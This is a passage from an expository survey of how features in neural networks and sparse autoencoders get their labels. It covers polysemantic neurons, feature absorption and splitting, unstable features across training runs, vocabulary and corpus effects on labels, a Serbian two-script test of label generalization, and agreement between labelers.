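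With features, the question applies both to the words in the labels and to the features themselves. Choosing the size of a dictionary looks more like drawing lines for a purpose than like discovering elements. But the network's activations constrain the result, since most ways of dividing them up would reconstruct them badly. The predictions in the table can be tested on either view, because testing them means comparing a label with a feature's recorded behavior. The philosophical answer matters more for deciding how to fix a bad label. If a network has one correct set of features and the autoencoder has found it, a bad label needs only better wording. If there are many possible sets, some labels may be bad because the feature itself divides the network awkwardly, and rewording them won't help.

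## Does one feature stand for one concept?

The extraction method determines which inputs are grouped into a feature before a labeler sees it, so the labeler can choose only the words that describe the group. If the method puts unrelated things into one feature, or splits a concept in two at an odd place, even a careful labeler may write a misleading label.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers first encountered this problem in image classifiers, where some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron, found earlier by Chris Olah and colleagues, that responds equally to parts of cars and to cats' paws. They add their own example, a neuron in the classifier Inception V3 that responds to apples and to sports fields. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and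 those that respond to a single thing monosemantic.

To separate the meanings, O'Mahony and colleagues took the 100 images that activated a neuron most and grouped those that produced similar activations across the whole layer. The apple neuron's images fell into three groups: apples, sports, and three pictures dominated by a net-like pattern. The method discards any group of fewer than five images, so it dropped the net-like pictures. A similar minimum-size rule puts "Prime Minister" in a leftover category in the Australian list of occupations.

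The number of concepts the method finds for a neuron also depends on an adjustable threshold. Another neuron in the same layer responds to underwater scenes. At one threshold the method finds two concepts, scuba divers and general underwater views such as coral, and at a looser threshold it finds only one. Few people would treat apples and football pitches as one concept, but whether divers and coral are one concept or two depends on what the user wants to do with the answer. O'Mahony and colleagues present the adjustable threshold as an advantage. They suspect it may be better to think of concepts as varying continuously inside the network than as located in separate neurons.

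A neuron can also look monosemantic only because of the text researchers happened to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ones that most activated a given neuron. These sentences seemed to share an obvious theme, but the most activating sentences from a different dataset seemed to share a different one. The team attributes this partly to the shape of BERT's internal space and partly to the fact that any common text collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They found the same illusion in linear combinations of neurons. An SAE feature is also a direction that combines many neurons, so switching from neurons to features does not remove this risk.

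### How far sparse autoencoders helped

The blind scoring of neurons and features showed that SAEs reduced polysemanticity. Later work has looked for the polysemanticity that remains. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes the largest such comparison, covering more than 600 SAEs.

The usual tests of feature labels can miss one of a feature's meanings. Suppose a feature fires only on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample of text will probably contain neither. In that case, a judge given the label "Socrates" will answer "not active" every time and get a perfect score, although the label omits half of what the feature responds to. Detection tests that include activating snippets largely avoid this problem, provided that the snippets cover both meanings.

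In Zhang and Wang's own test, a judge read a feature's label and ordered three texts by whether they activated the feature weakly, moderately or strongly. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The researchers then divided the features in each dictionary by dominance, the average share of all activation that a feature accounts for. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, which make up most of the reconstruction, and 64.1 percent for the rest. Most labels are therefore informative, but the judge still got more than a third of the orderings wrong.

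The gap is small, appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs, and was not significant in two of the seven designs. A wrong ordering may also come from the label or the judge rather than the feature. To rule this out, Zhang and Wang trained 210 small SAEs on artificial data whose true concepts they knew, and used no language model as judge. The dominant features were again less likely to stay within a single concept.

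A feature's weaker activations may also have extra meanings, as with the buffer feature that also fired on Buffy. It is unclear how common this is, because weak activations contain noise as well as meaning, and the comparison by dominance does not separate them from strong ones.

### Giving one feature several labels

If a feature has several meanings, the obvious remedy is to let it have several labels. Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, built a pipeline that does this:

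1. Run the model over web text and, for each feature, collect about 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of its activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters by similarity.
3. Show a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and have it write a label for that cluster.

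PRISM gives every feature five labels. It rates the feature as monosemantic if the labels are close in meaning and polysemantic if they differ widely. OpenAI had listed one neuron in the model GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test a label, the researchers generate new texts that fit it and check whether the feature responds more strongly to them than to control texts. The score is the probability that it does, so chance is 0.5. They compared PRISM with methods that produce a single label per feature, using OpenAI's original method on GPT-2 XL and a newer one on the other models.

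| Units labeled | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features in Gemma Scope | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if all five are guesses. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still scored 0.65, as good as the single-label method with the right labels. PRISM's 0.85 for neurons should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5, and it is still a clear improvement. There is no improvement for SAE features, perhaps because fewer of them have several meanings. By PRISM's ratings, the Gemma Scope features were the most monosemantic of the units tested.

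Kopf and colleagues also checked PRISM against human judgment. One co-author labeled the clusters for six features without seeing PRISM's labels and rated how mixed each feature was. These ratings correlated highly with the automatic ones, but six features rated by one co-author are very little evidence.

Giving a feature several labels reduces the pressure to force a mixed feature into one description, but somebody still has to decide how many meanings there are. PRISM always makes five clusters, however many meanings the feature has. It also uses only the top 1 percent of activations, so it would miss meanings that appear only among weaker ones.

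### Splitting and absorption

Extraction can also err in the opposite direction by spreading one concept over several features. This is called feature splitting, as when the base64 feature became three in a larger dictionary. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in Gemma Scope for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognize and label, and for some purposes two features are more useful than one.

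Chanin and colleagues also found a type of splitting that is harder to notice. They gave the model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and looked for the features that carry information about first letters. Feature 6510 in one dictionary fires on most words that start with S, and anyone reading its examples would label it "starts with S". But on the word "short", feature 1085 fires instead.

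The experimenters checked that feature 1085 supplies the missing information about the first letter of "short". Setting it to zero on that word damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. They then removed only the part of feature 1085 that points in the "starts with S" direction, and setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. Feature 1085 had therefore taken over the information about the first letter for this one word, which the experimenters call absorption.

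The training objective for an SAE penalizes active features, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by combining two concepts in one feature. For example, a text might contain 100 words that start with S, ten of which are the word "short". The network's activation for each of the 100 contains one unit of a "starts with S" direction, and for each of the ten it also contains one unit of a "short" direction at right angles to the first. A person would want two features, which both fire on "short" with strength 1. But the SAE can rebuild the same activation with a single feature that points halfway between the two directions and fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

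| | Two clean features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total strength over all 100 words | 90 + 20 = 110 | 90 + 14.1 = 104.1 |
| Reconstruction error | none | none |

Training favors absorption because it lets the SAE use fewer active features without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they had chosen. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that failed to fire when the specific one was present. In SAEs trained on real language models, they found absorption in every one they tested, including hundreds published by other groups, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

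Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove for a pair of features that the usual penalty always favors absorption and splitting over the clean arrangement. So does the common alternative of allowing only a fixed number of active features per input. They attribute this to both rules being applied to one input at a time, so that nothing makes the SAE handle the same concept in the same way on the next input. They add a penalty computed over many inputs together. For each feature, it squares the strengths, adds them up and takes the square root, and it applies only to features that point in similar directions. In the example above, this gives $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{10}$, or 13.2, for the clean arrangement and $\sqrt{90} + \sqrt{20}$, or 14.0, for absorption, so the clean arrangement now has the lower penalty. The guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88 percent of the absorption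 pairs they examined. They report less splitting and absorption without a loss of accuracy, so the problem may lie in current training methods rather than in SAEs themselves.

Absorption is especially awkward for labels because a reader cannot detect it from one feature's label and examples. Kim and colleagues describe a pair of features in Gemma 2 9B that an expert noticed while comparing features side by side. Feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 fires only on "state". A label about words starting with "sta" fits all of the first feature's examples, and "references to 'state'" fits the second's. A reader has to compare the two features to see that the first covers every "sta" word except "state". Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting because the boundary between the features does not follow any conceptual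 difference.

There may still be a reason for the boundary. "State" is a common word with its own meaning, so it makes sense for a dictionary to have a feature for it. But it makes no sense to a human reader that the other feature stops firing on "state". An accurate label would have to be something like "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'", and a labeler who sees only the examples on which a feature fires cannot know about the exception.

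The three experts in that study ended up with between 18 and 57 features of this kind out of 16,384, though a classifier trained on their judgments assigned some of them. These counts may be too low, because the search started from pairs of features with similar directions. Feature 1085, the one for "short", has a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction on a scale where 1 is identical, so a search of this kind would probably miss it.

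Two features can also fire in different contexts but have nearly the same effect on the model's output. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia 160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two hardly ever fire together, so a labeler would reasonably give them different labels, which would be correct but wouldn't show what the features have in common. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations, both made the same next word more likely, by nearly the same amount, and their overall effects on the output were almost identical.

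### Other dictionaries for the same network

A bad boundary would matter less if it were an isolated error in an otherwise fixed set of features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

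They first moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they overlapped with features already there, so the same information was counted twice. In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, 657 features in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

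Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can give combinations of concepts their own features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and each shape, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and need only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favors this, although "blue square" adds nothing to "blue" and "square". To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that they summarize as scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for rugby into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities.

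These decompositions are approximate, accounting for 55 percent of the variation in the feature directions, but they are not arbitrary. When a language model read the labels of the parts and had to pick the original feature out of five, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

"Albert Einstein" is a good label for that feature, but the size of the dictionary determines whether the network has a unit for Einstein or a combination of several more general units. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective, and recommend trying several and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models, neither large, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

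SAEs of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can still learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting numbers, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent of runs or fewer.

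Stable and unstable features tend to get different labels. Among labels with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of those for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1 percent of the labels for unstable features and 32.0 percent of those for stable ones. A typical label for an unstable feature is "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a typical label for a stable one describes reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The language model GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 percent accuracy from the labels alone.

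Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less. Removing many of them changed the predictions only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The number of unstable features depends on the design of the SAE. With the original penalty on feature strengths, fewer than 1 percent of features were unstable, but the reconstruction was less accurate.

A high detection score does not guarantee that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, some features received labels with high detection scores, but almost none of these features reappeared from one run to the next. A label can therefore accurately describe a pattern in the text even if the feature it names is an artifact of one training run.

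### The same region under different axes

There is good reason to doubt that unstable features are accidents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable features rarely reappear in other runs, the region of activation space they occupy together does. The directions that best summarized one run's unstable features also summarized those of other runs well.

If several things that a network represents lie in one plane, an SAE can choose many different sets of directions within that plane and reconstruct the activations about equally well, much as two surveyors can cover the same field with grids laid at different angles. The researchers built an artificial case with 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers present this as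 one possible cause of the instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

This means that the SAEs are finding something that is really in the network, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring about the labels, because people attach them to single features, and in these regions the single features are the part that changes. A label for the whole region would last longer, but existing directories have no entries for regions.

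### Does a network have to consist of features?

The search for a complete dictionary of features rests on an assumption that some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. A weaker hypothesis is that networks represent many things as directions in their activations, and there is plenty of evidence for it. For example, Chanin and colleagues showed that a simple classifier can read the first letter of a word from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The strong hypothesis is that everything a network computes consists of such directions. In its most ambitious form, each direction also has a single meaning that people can understand, so a large enough list of labeled features would fully describe the network.

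Critics doubt that the world divides into simple concepts for features to match. Even for a seemingly simple concept like "dog", it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a part of it, a variation on it or a separate concept. Some of a network's internal quantities may also have no meaning outside the computation. Many computer programs, for example, contain a counter that tracks how often a step has been repeated. No set of example inputs would reveal what the counter is, because its meaning lies in how the rest of the program uses it. If a language model contains something similar, a labeler who reads the examples that activate it will find either no pattern or a spurious one.

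Other concepts may be continuous. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activations for the days of the week form a circle. An SAE can place features at various points around a circle, just as languages divide the color spectrum in different places, and no single division is correct. This would also explain some of the instability between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Usha Bhalla and colleagues that a concept with several dimensions allows several equally valid sets of features.

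The most radical objection is that a system can know how to do something without representing that knowledge anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead and compared the outcomes. The reason for the choice lies in the program as a whole, and no single component contains it. Animals likewise behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal internally.

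The features that SAEs find can still be real despite these objections, and about half of those in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run. But the objections are a reason not to treat a dictionary as complete. Even if every label is right, failing to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model cannot deceive. The feature may exist only in a larger dictionary, several features may represent deception together, or the model may be able to deceive without a feature for it.

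## Whose vocabulary and whose examples shape the labels?

Even when a feature has one clear meaning, a labeler has to choose words for it based on examples that somebody else picked. Those words have come from fixed lists of concepts, researchers' descriptions of what they saw, and more recently, language models following a prompt.

### Words from a fixed list

Before language models could write labels, researchers matched a network's units to concepts that people had already marked in pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with 1,197 visual concepts, each named by an English word and most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For every unit in an image classifier, they kept only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They then compared these places with the places that showed each concept:

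$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where at least one of these is true}}$$

The unit got the name of the concept with the highest score, as long as the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8 percent of their area.

Bau and colleagues' list of labels had 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colors. They merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and barred 29 words as too general, such as "machine" for a car. The color names were the common English ones, whereas a Russian list would have had separate words for light and dark blue. The team acknowledged that a unit would score badly if it matched a concept that people understand but the list lacks. Human raters accepted fewer labels where the list had fewer words. Among units that people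 could interpret, the raters accepted 71 percent of the labels in the highest of five layers, where many units respond to objects, but only 37 percent in the lowest, where colors and textures dominate.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used a much longer list, the 20,000 most frequent English words, and needed no labeled images. They trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. This let them compare a feature's direction directly with the numbers for each word and label the feature with the closest word.

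Some word on the list is always the closest match for a feature, even if it fits poorly. Two features that responded to different kinds of bridge were both labeled "bridge". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got its own name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. This is a clear case of forced fit, because only the list changed. It would be hard to spot, since anyone who saw a feature labeled "lisbon" would reasonably assume that the model recognizes the city. In a user study, people judged some features to be consistent but inaccurately named, and Rao and colleagues think the list of single words may be part of the reason.

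Network Dissection leaves a unit unlabeled if nothing on its list scores above a threshold, so units that don't fit the list end up in a residual category. Rao and colleagues' basic method has no threshold, so features that don't fit its vocabulary get the wrong word. They added a cutoff for one of their evaluations, which replaces wrong labels with missing ones.

### Words that people and language models choose

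A person writing a label can use any phrase. Bau and colleagues show a unit that their method labeled "crosswalk" and a person labeled "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the pictures, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a window blind.

People also lack words for some units. In the same study, raters did not accept the human-written label for 41 percent of units in the lowest layer (39 of 96), compared with 24 percent in the highest (62 of 256). Some of these units may have had no consistent pattern to describe. But among the labels that passed, a second group of raters accepted a smaller share in the lowest layer (82 percent) than in the highest (91 percent). Bau and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to recognize and agree on objects and parts than shapes and textures. If so, free description favors things that have everyday names,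 even without a fixed list of labels.

Language models have a large vocabulary, but the labeling prompt steers them toward a small part of it. In the prompt they published, Van der Ben and colleagues instruct the labeler to write one or two specific, concise sentences about the pattern common to all the examples, and to state when the pattern is unclear. They also give two sample answers, "Mathematical equations and formulas" and "Python source code and programming constructs". Both name a topic, so a labeler that imitates them may well report a topic when the feature responds to a grammatical role or a position in the sentence. Changing the sample answers would be an easy way to test this.

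Short labels can also lose the context that gives a word its meaning. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in having years of experience under one's belt. Its label, "belt", suggests clothing and was too vague to help a language model write new texts that would activate the feature.

Researchers can also do without a written label. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that lets users choose between a label from a language model, the vocabulary tokens most closely associated with a feature, and the examples that activate it. With the last two, users have to interpret the feature themselves.

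### Whose examples the labeler sees

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same 123 neurons of a scene classifier, using a different collection of labeled images each time. Sixty got very different labels. One changed from "pool-table" to "horse", and another from "washer" to "bicycle". Other changes were trivial, such as "plant" becoming "potted-plant".

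When the researchers checked how well a neuron matched the label from the other collection, the score was usually below the 0.04 threshold, which suggests that most neurons were not responding to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the images in one collection and 0.5 percent in the other. Each collection also has its own set of labeled concepts, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the examples from that of the vocabulary.

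Van der Ben and colleagues come closer to separating them, because their labeler could use any words. They had it label the same SAE features from two general collections of web text, from Wikipedia and from computer code, and measured how similar the resulting labels were in meaning, with 1 for identical. They did this for two language models:

| What changed | Similarity of labels, Pythia 160M | Similarity of labels, Apertus 8B |
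|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The language model that writes the label | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The sample of strong examples from one corpus | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Only the phrasing of a finished label | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Changing the corpus altered the labels about as much as changing the labeler did. The size of either effect is unclear, because even unrelated labels may score well above zero on a measure like this.

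A narrow corpus can make a label too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the corpus, the labeler will probably describe the feature as one for "Tom", and testing the label on the same corpus will not expose the mistake. To estimate how common this is, the researchers ran what they call an informal check, in which language models turned labels into search patterns. About half of the labels they tried matched the feature's behavior almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

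The labeler can also use evidence that does not depend on a corpus. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labels based on activating texts with labels based on the words that a feature promotes in the model's output. One feature had appeared to be dead, meaning nothing activated it. Its output words led to a label about gaming, players and game mechanics, and that label helped the researchers activate it.

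### One meaning in two alphabets

Corpora differ in content as well as in language and style, so it is hard to tell which of these affects a label. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other exactly, changing the script but not the language, wording or meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test whether features respond to what their labels describe when the same content appears in a different script.

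Karne took 300 sentences about news, travel and general knowledge from a set of professional translations in English, Russian and Serbian, and converted the Serbian sentences to Latin script to make a second Serbian version. A language model wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. Karne ran the resulting 3,600 texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of the 16,384 SAE features in each layer fired on the last token of each text.

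Karne first tested whether features respond to meaning across languages. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in language, script and wording, so any features they share beyond those that unrelated sentences share should reflect meaning. Karne measured overlap by dividing the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. In one middle layer, where a text activates about 22 features, an overlap of 0.39 means about 12 shared features and 0.13 means about 5. The same Serbian sentence written in Latin and Cyrillic scripts had an overlap of 0.73.

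To test the labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite had labeled them through Neuronpedia, which covers four of the model's layers. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, script or a particular language instead of content. Karne counted a miss when one of the remaining features failed to fire on another version of the sentence. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

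These are the miss rates for the features with Claude's labels, in percent:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic divided by Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is about four times the rate for English. In layer 16, it is only 1.4 times as high, and the small difference between the two scripts there could be due to chance. Karne found the same ordering in two smaller Gemma models. In the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, features in the deepest layer tested missed more than half of the Serbian sentences. Karne did not repeat the label test on models from other families.

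Karne warns that the absolute gaps between English and Serbian are upper bounds. Karne selected features that fired on both an English and a Russian version of a sentence, and the English paraphrase and Russian original are closely related to those versions. Features selected for firing on Serbian would probably have done better in Serbian and worse in English. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because Karne used neither Serbian version for selection.

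The features still respond to much of the content in Serbian. In layer 53 they failed to fire on 35 percent of the matching Cyrillic sentences, compared with 96 percent of unrelated ones. These figures cover only the last token. A feature may have fired earlier, perhaps on the word for "skier", so the figures do not measure how often someone monitoring the whole text would miss the content.

### Is the label wrong, or is the feature unreliable?

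A miss has two possible explanations. The label may describe something broader than, or different from, what the feature responds to, in which case a better label would fix the problem. Or the label may name the right concept, but the feature may detect it less reliably in languages that were rare in the model's training. A better label could then only warn the reader about those languages.

Karne favors the second explanation because the Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio was almost the same for both labelers (1.35 and 1.36 in layer 53). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the miss rate records only whether a feature fired, and the label's wording affects it only by deciding whether the feature stays in the sample. Better evidence is that the ratios hardly changed when Karne restored the excluded features. The two Serbian versions also have the same meaning, so a label that correctly describes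 only content cannot explain why a feature fires on one and not the other. The gap between the scripts must come from the model or its features.

The amount of training text is a plausible cause. In a large public crawl of the web, 40 to 45 percent of pages are mainly in English, 6 to 7 percent in Russian and less than 0.3 percent in Serbian. By one estimate, about 70 percent of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, but the crawl figures describe the web in general, not the text that Google used to train Gemma. Cyrillic Serbian also breaks into about 15 percent more tokens than the same text in Latin script. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3 percent of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts, but that check averaged over all layers and did not look at the misses in the deep layers, where the gap is largest.

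It is also possible that a different feature represents the concept. Karne points out that when a specific feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place. This would resemble absorption, except that the feature would fail to fire on a script instead of a word like "short".

Bad labels also account for some of the misses. Karne read 60 misses by hand. In 92 percent of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labeled concept in only 58 percent. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept, so the label could not explain those firings either. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had fired on a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners. Karne judged all 60 cases alone and could see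 which script had been missed, so these percentages are rough.

A label can therefore omit some of what activates a feature without showing that the feature is less reliable in some languages. Karne suggests drawing the labeler's examples from several languages or flagging features that respond inconsistently, but has not tested either idea. Both would make the labels more accurate, but neither would make the features work better in Serbian.

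### Does it matter who the labeler is?

There is very little direct evidence on whether a labeler's culture, profession or native language affects feature labels. None of the studies described here gave the same features and examples to different groups of people, such as Serbian and American readers or biologists and programmers, and compared the labels they wrote. Karne recruited native speakers to check paraphrases, not labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, GPT-4.1 labeled all 540 language-specific features from their 40 strongest examples. Because the study used only one labeler, we can't tell which parts of the wording come from that labeler's habits.

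Language models may bring a cultural bias to the labels they write. According to *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), they often default to Western or English-speaking norms, whatever language they are working in. But the paper is about the text that models generate for users, and a model might show a bias there without showing it when it describes a list of snippets. The paper calls research that combines culture and interpretability "nascent".

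It would not be hard to test whether a labeler's country or language affects the labels. Researchers could pick features that respond to food, family life, religion or law, and show their examples to labelers from several countries, or to one language model prompted in several languages. They would need to test all the labels for a feature on the same texts. Otherwise, a good label tested on Serbian texts could look culturally biased only because the feature fires unreliably in Serbian.

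## Do different labelers give a feature the same label?

Several research groups have shown the same units to more than one person, though not to compare cultures or professions. Some asked people to describe a unit in their own words, some asked them to choose from fixed categories, and some asked only whether an existing label fit. People tend to agree least when they write freely and most when they only judge an existing label, so an agreement figure means little unless you know which task people were given.

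### How much agreement is luck?

Two labelers who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two people choosing among fixed categories, subtracts this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

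Suppose two labelers sort 100 features from each of two dictionaries into "clear" and "unclear". About half the features are clear in the first dictionary, and nearly all are clear in the second.

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "clear" | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first labeler says "clear" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second labeler says "clear" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "unclear" | 45 | 5 |
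| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Each labeler called 90 of the 100 features in the second dictionary clear, so chance alone would produce agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. At least one labeler called 15 features unclear, but both did so for only five of them. Those 15 matter most to someone weeding out bad features, and the raw agreement of 90 percent doesn't show that the labelers disagreed on the other ten. If the two had agreed on 90 clear features and no unclear ones, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be −0.05.

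Raw agreement can also be high when the resulting scores match less closely. Jin and colleagues found that a language-model judge gave the same answers as people 97.3 percent of the time, but the scores based on those answers correlated at only 0.74.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so values from studies with different mixes of answers are only roughly comparable. It also requires fixed categories. If one person writes "wing" and another writes "open wing", someone has to decide whether that counts as agreement before calculating kappa.

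### Naming things freely

People choose different words even for familiar things. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously used for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20. Differences in wording between feature labels are therefore unsurprising, and many may be harmless.

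For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three crowd workers per unit described some 20,000 units from seven image networks. Each worker wrote one sentence in their own words after looking at the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. For one unit they wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three of the latter may fit the same pictures, but a reader who saw only "brown snakes" would not expect the unit to respond to a pole.

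The average similarity between workers' descriptions was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. The measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, so these numbers are not on the same scale as kappa. An automated labeler that learned from the workers' descriptions scored higher, at 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions of four networks it had not seen. Its descriptions were shorter than people's, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5, and used about 1,000 different words against about 4,600. A labeler that sticks to common phrases may come fairly close to everybody's wording, so the higher scores don't show that it described the units more accurately than people did.

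Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, compared how people grouped and named a network's activations. They used a network that recognizes birds and chose 12 species. For each species, they condensed 4,096 units into five that reproduced the network's decisions almost exactly. For each photograph, they kept only the units that supplied 90 percent of the evidence for the species, usually two or three. They then made an activation map for each of these units by highlighting the responsible region of the photograph, which gave them about 1,500 maps.

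Five annotators sorted each species' maps into whatever groups made sense to them and named the groups. They could leave a map out, and the system then displayed it as "other". For most species, they left out roughly 20 to 40 percent of the maps, and they largely left out the same ones. Maps were most often named by all five annotators, and next most often by none. Some of the unnamed maps looked like noise, highlighting the edge of the picture or a stretch of background. Others were recognizable but too rare to form a group, because the instructions ruled out groups of only one or two images.

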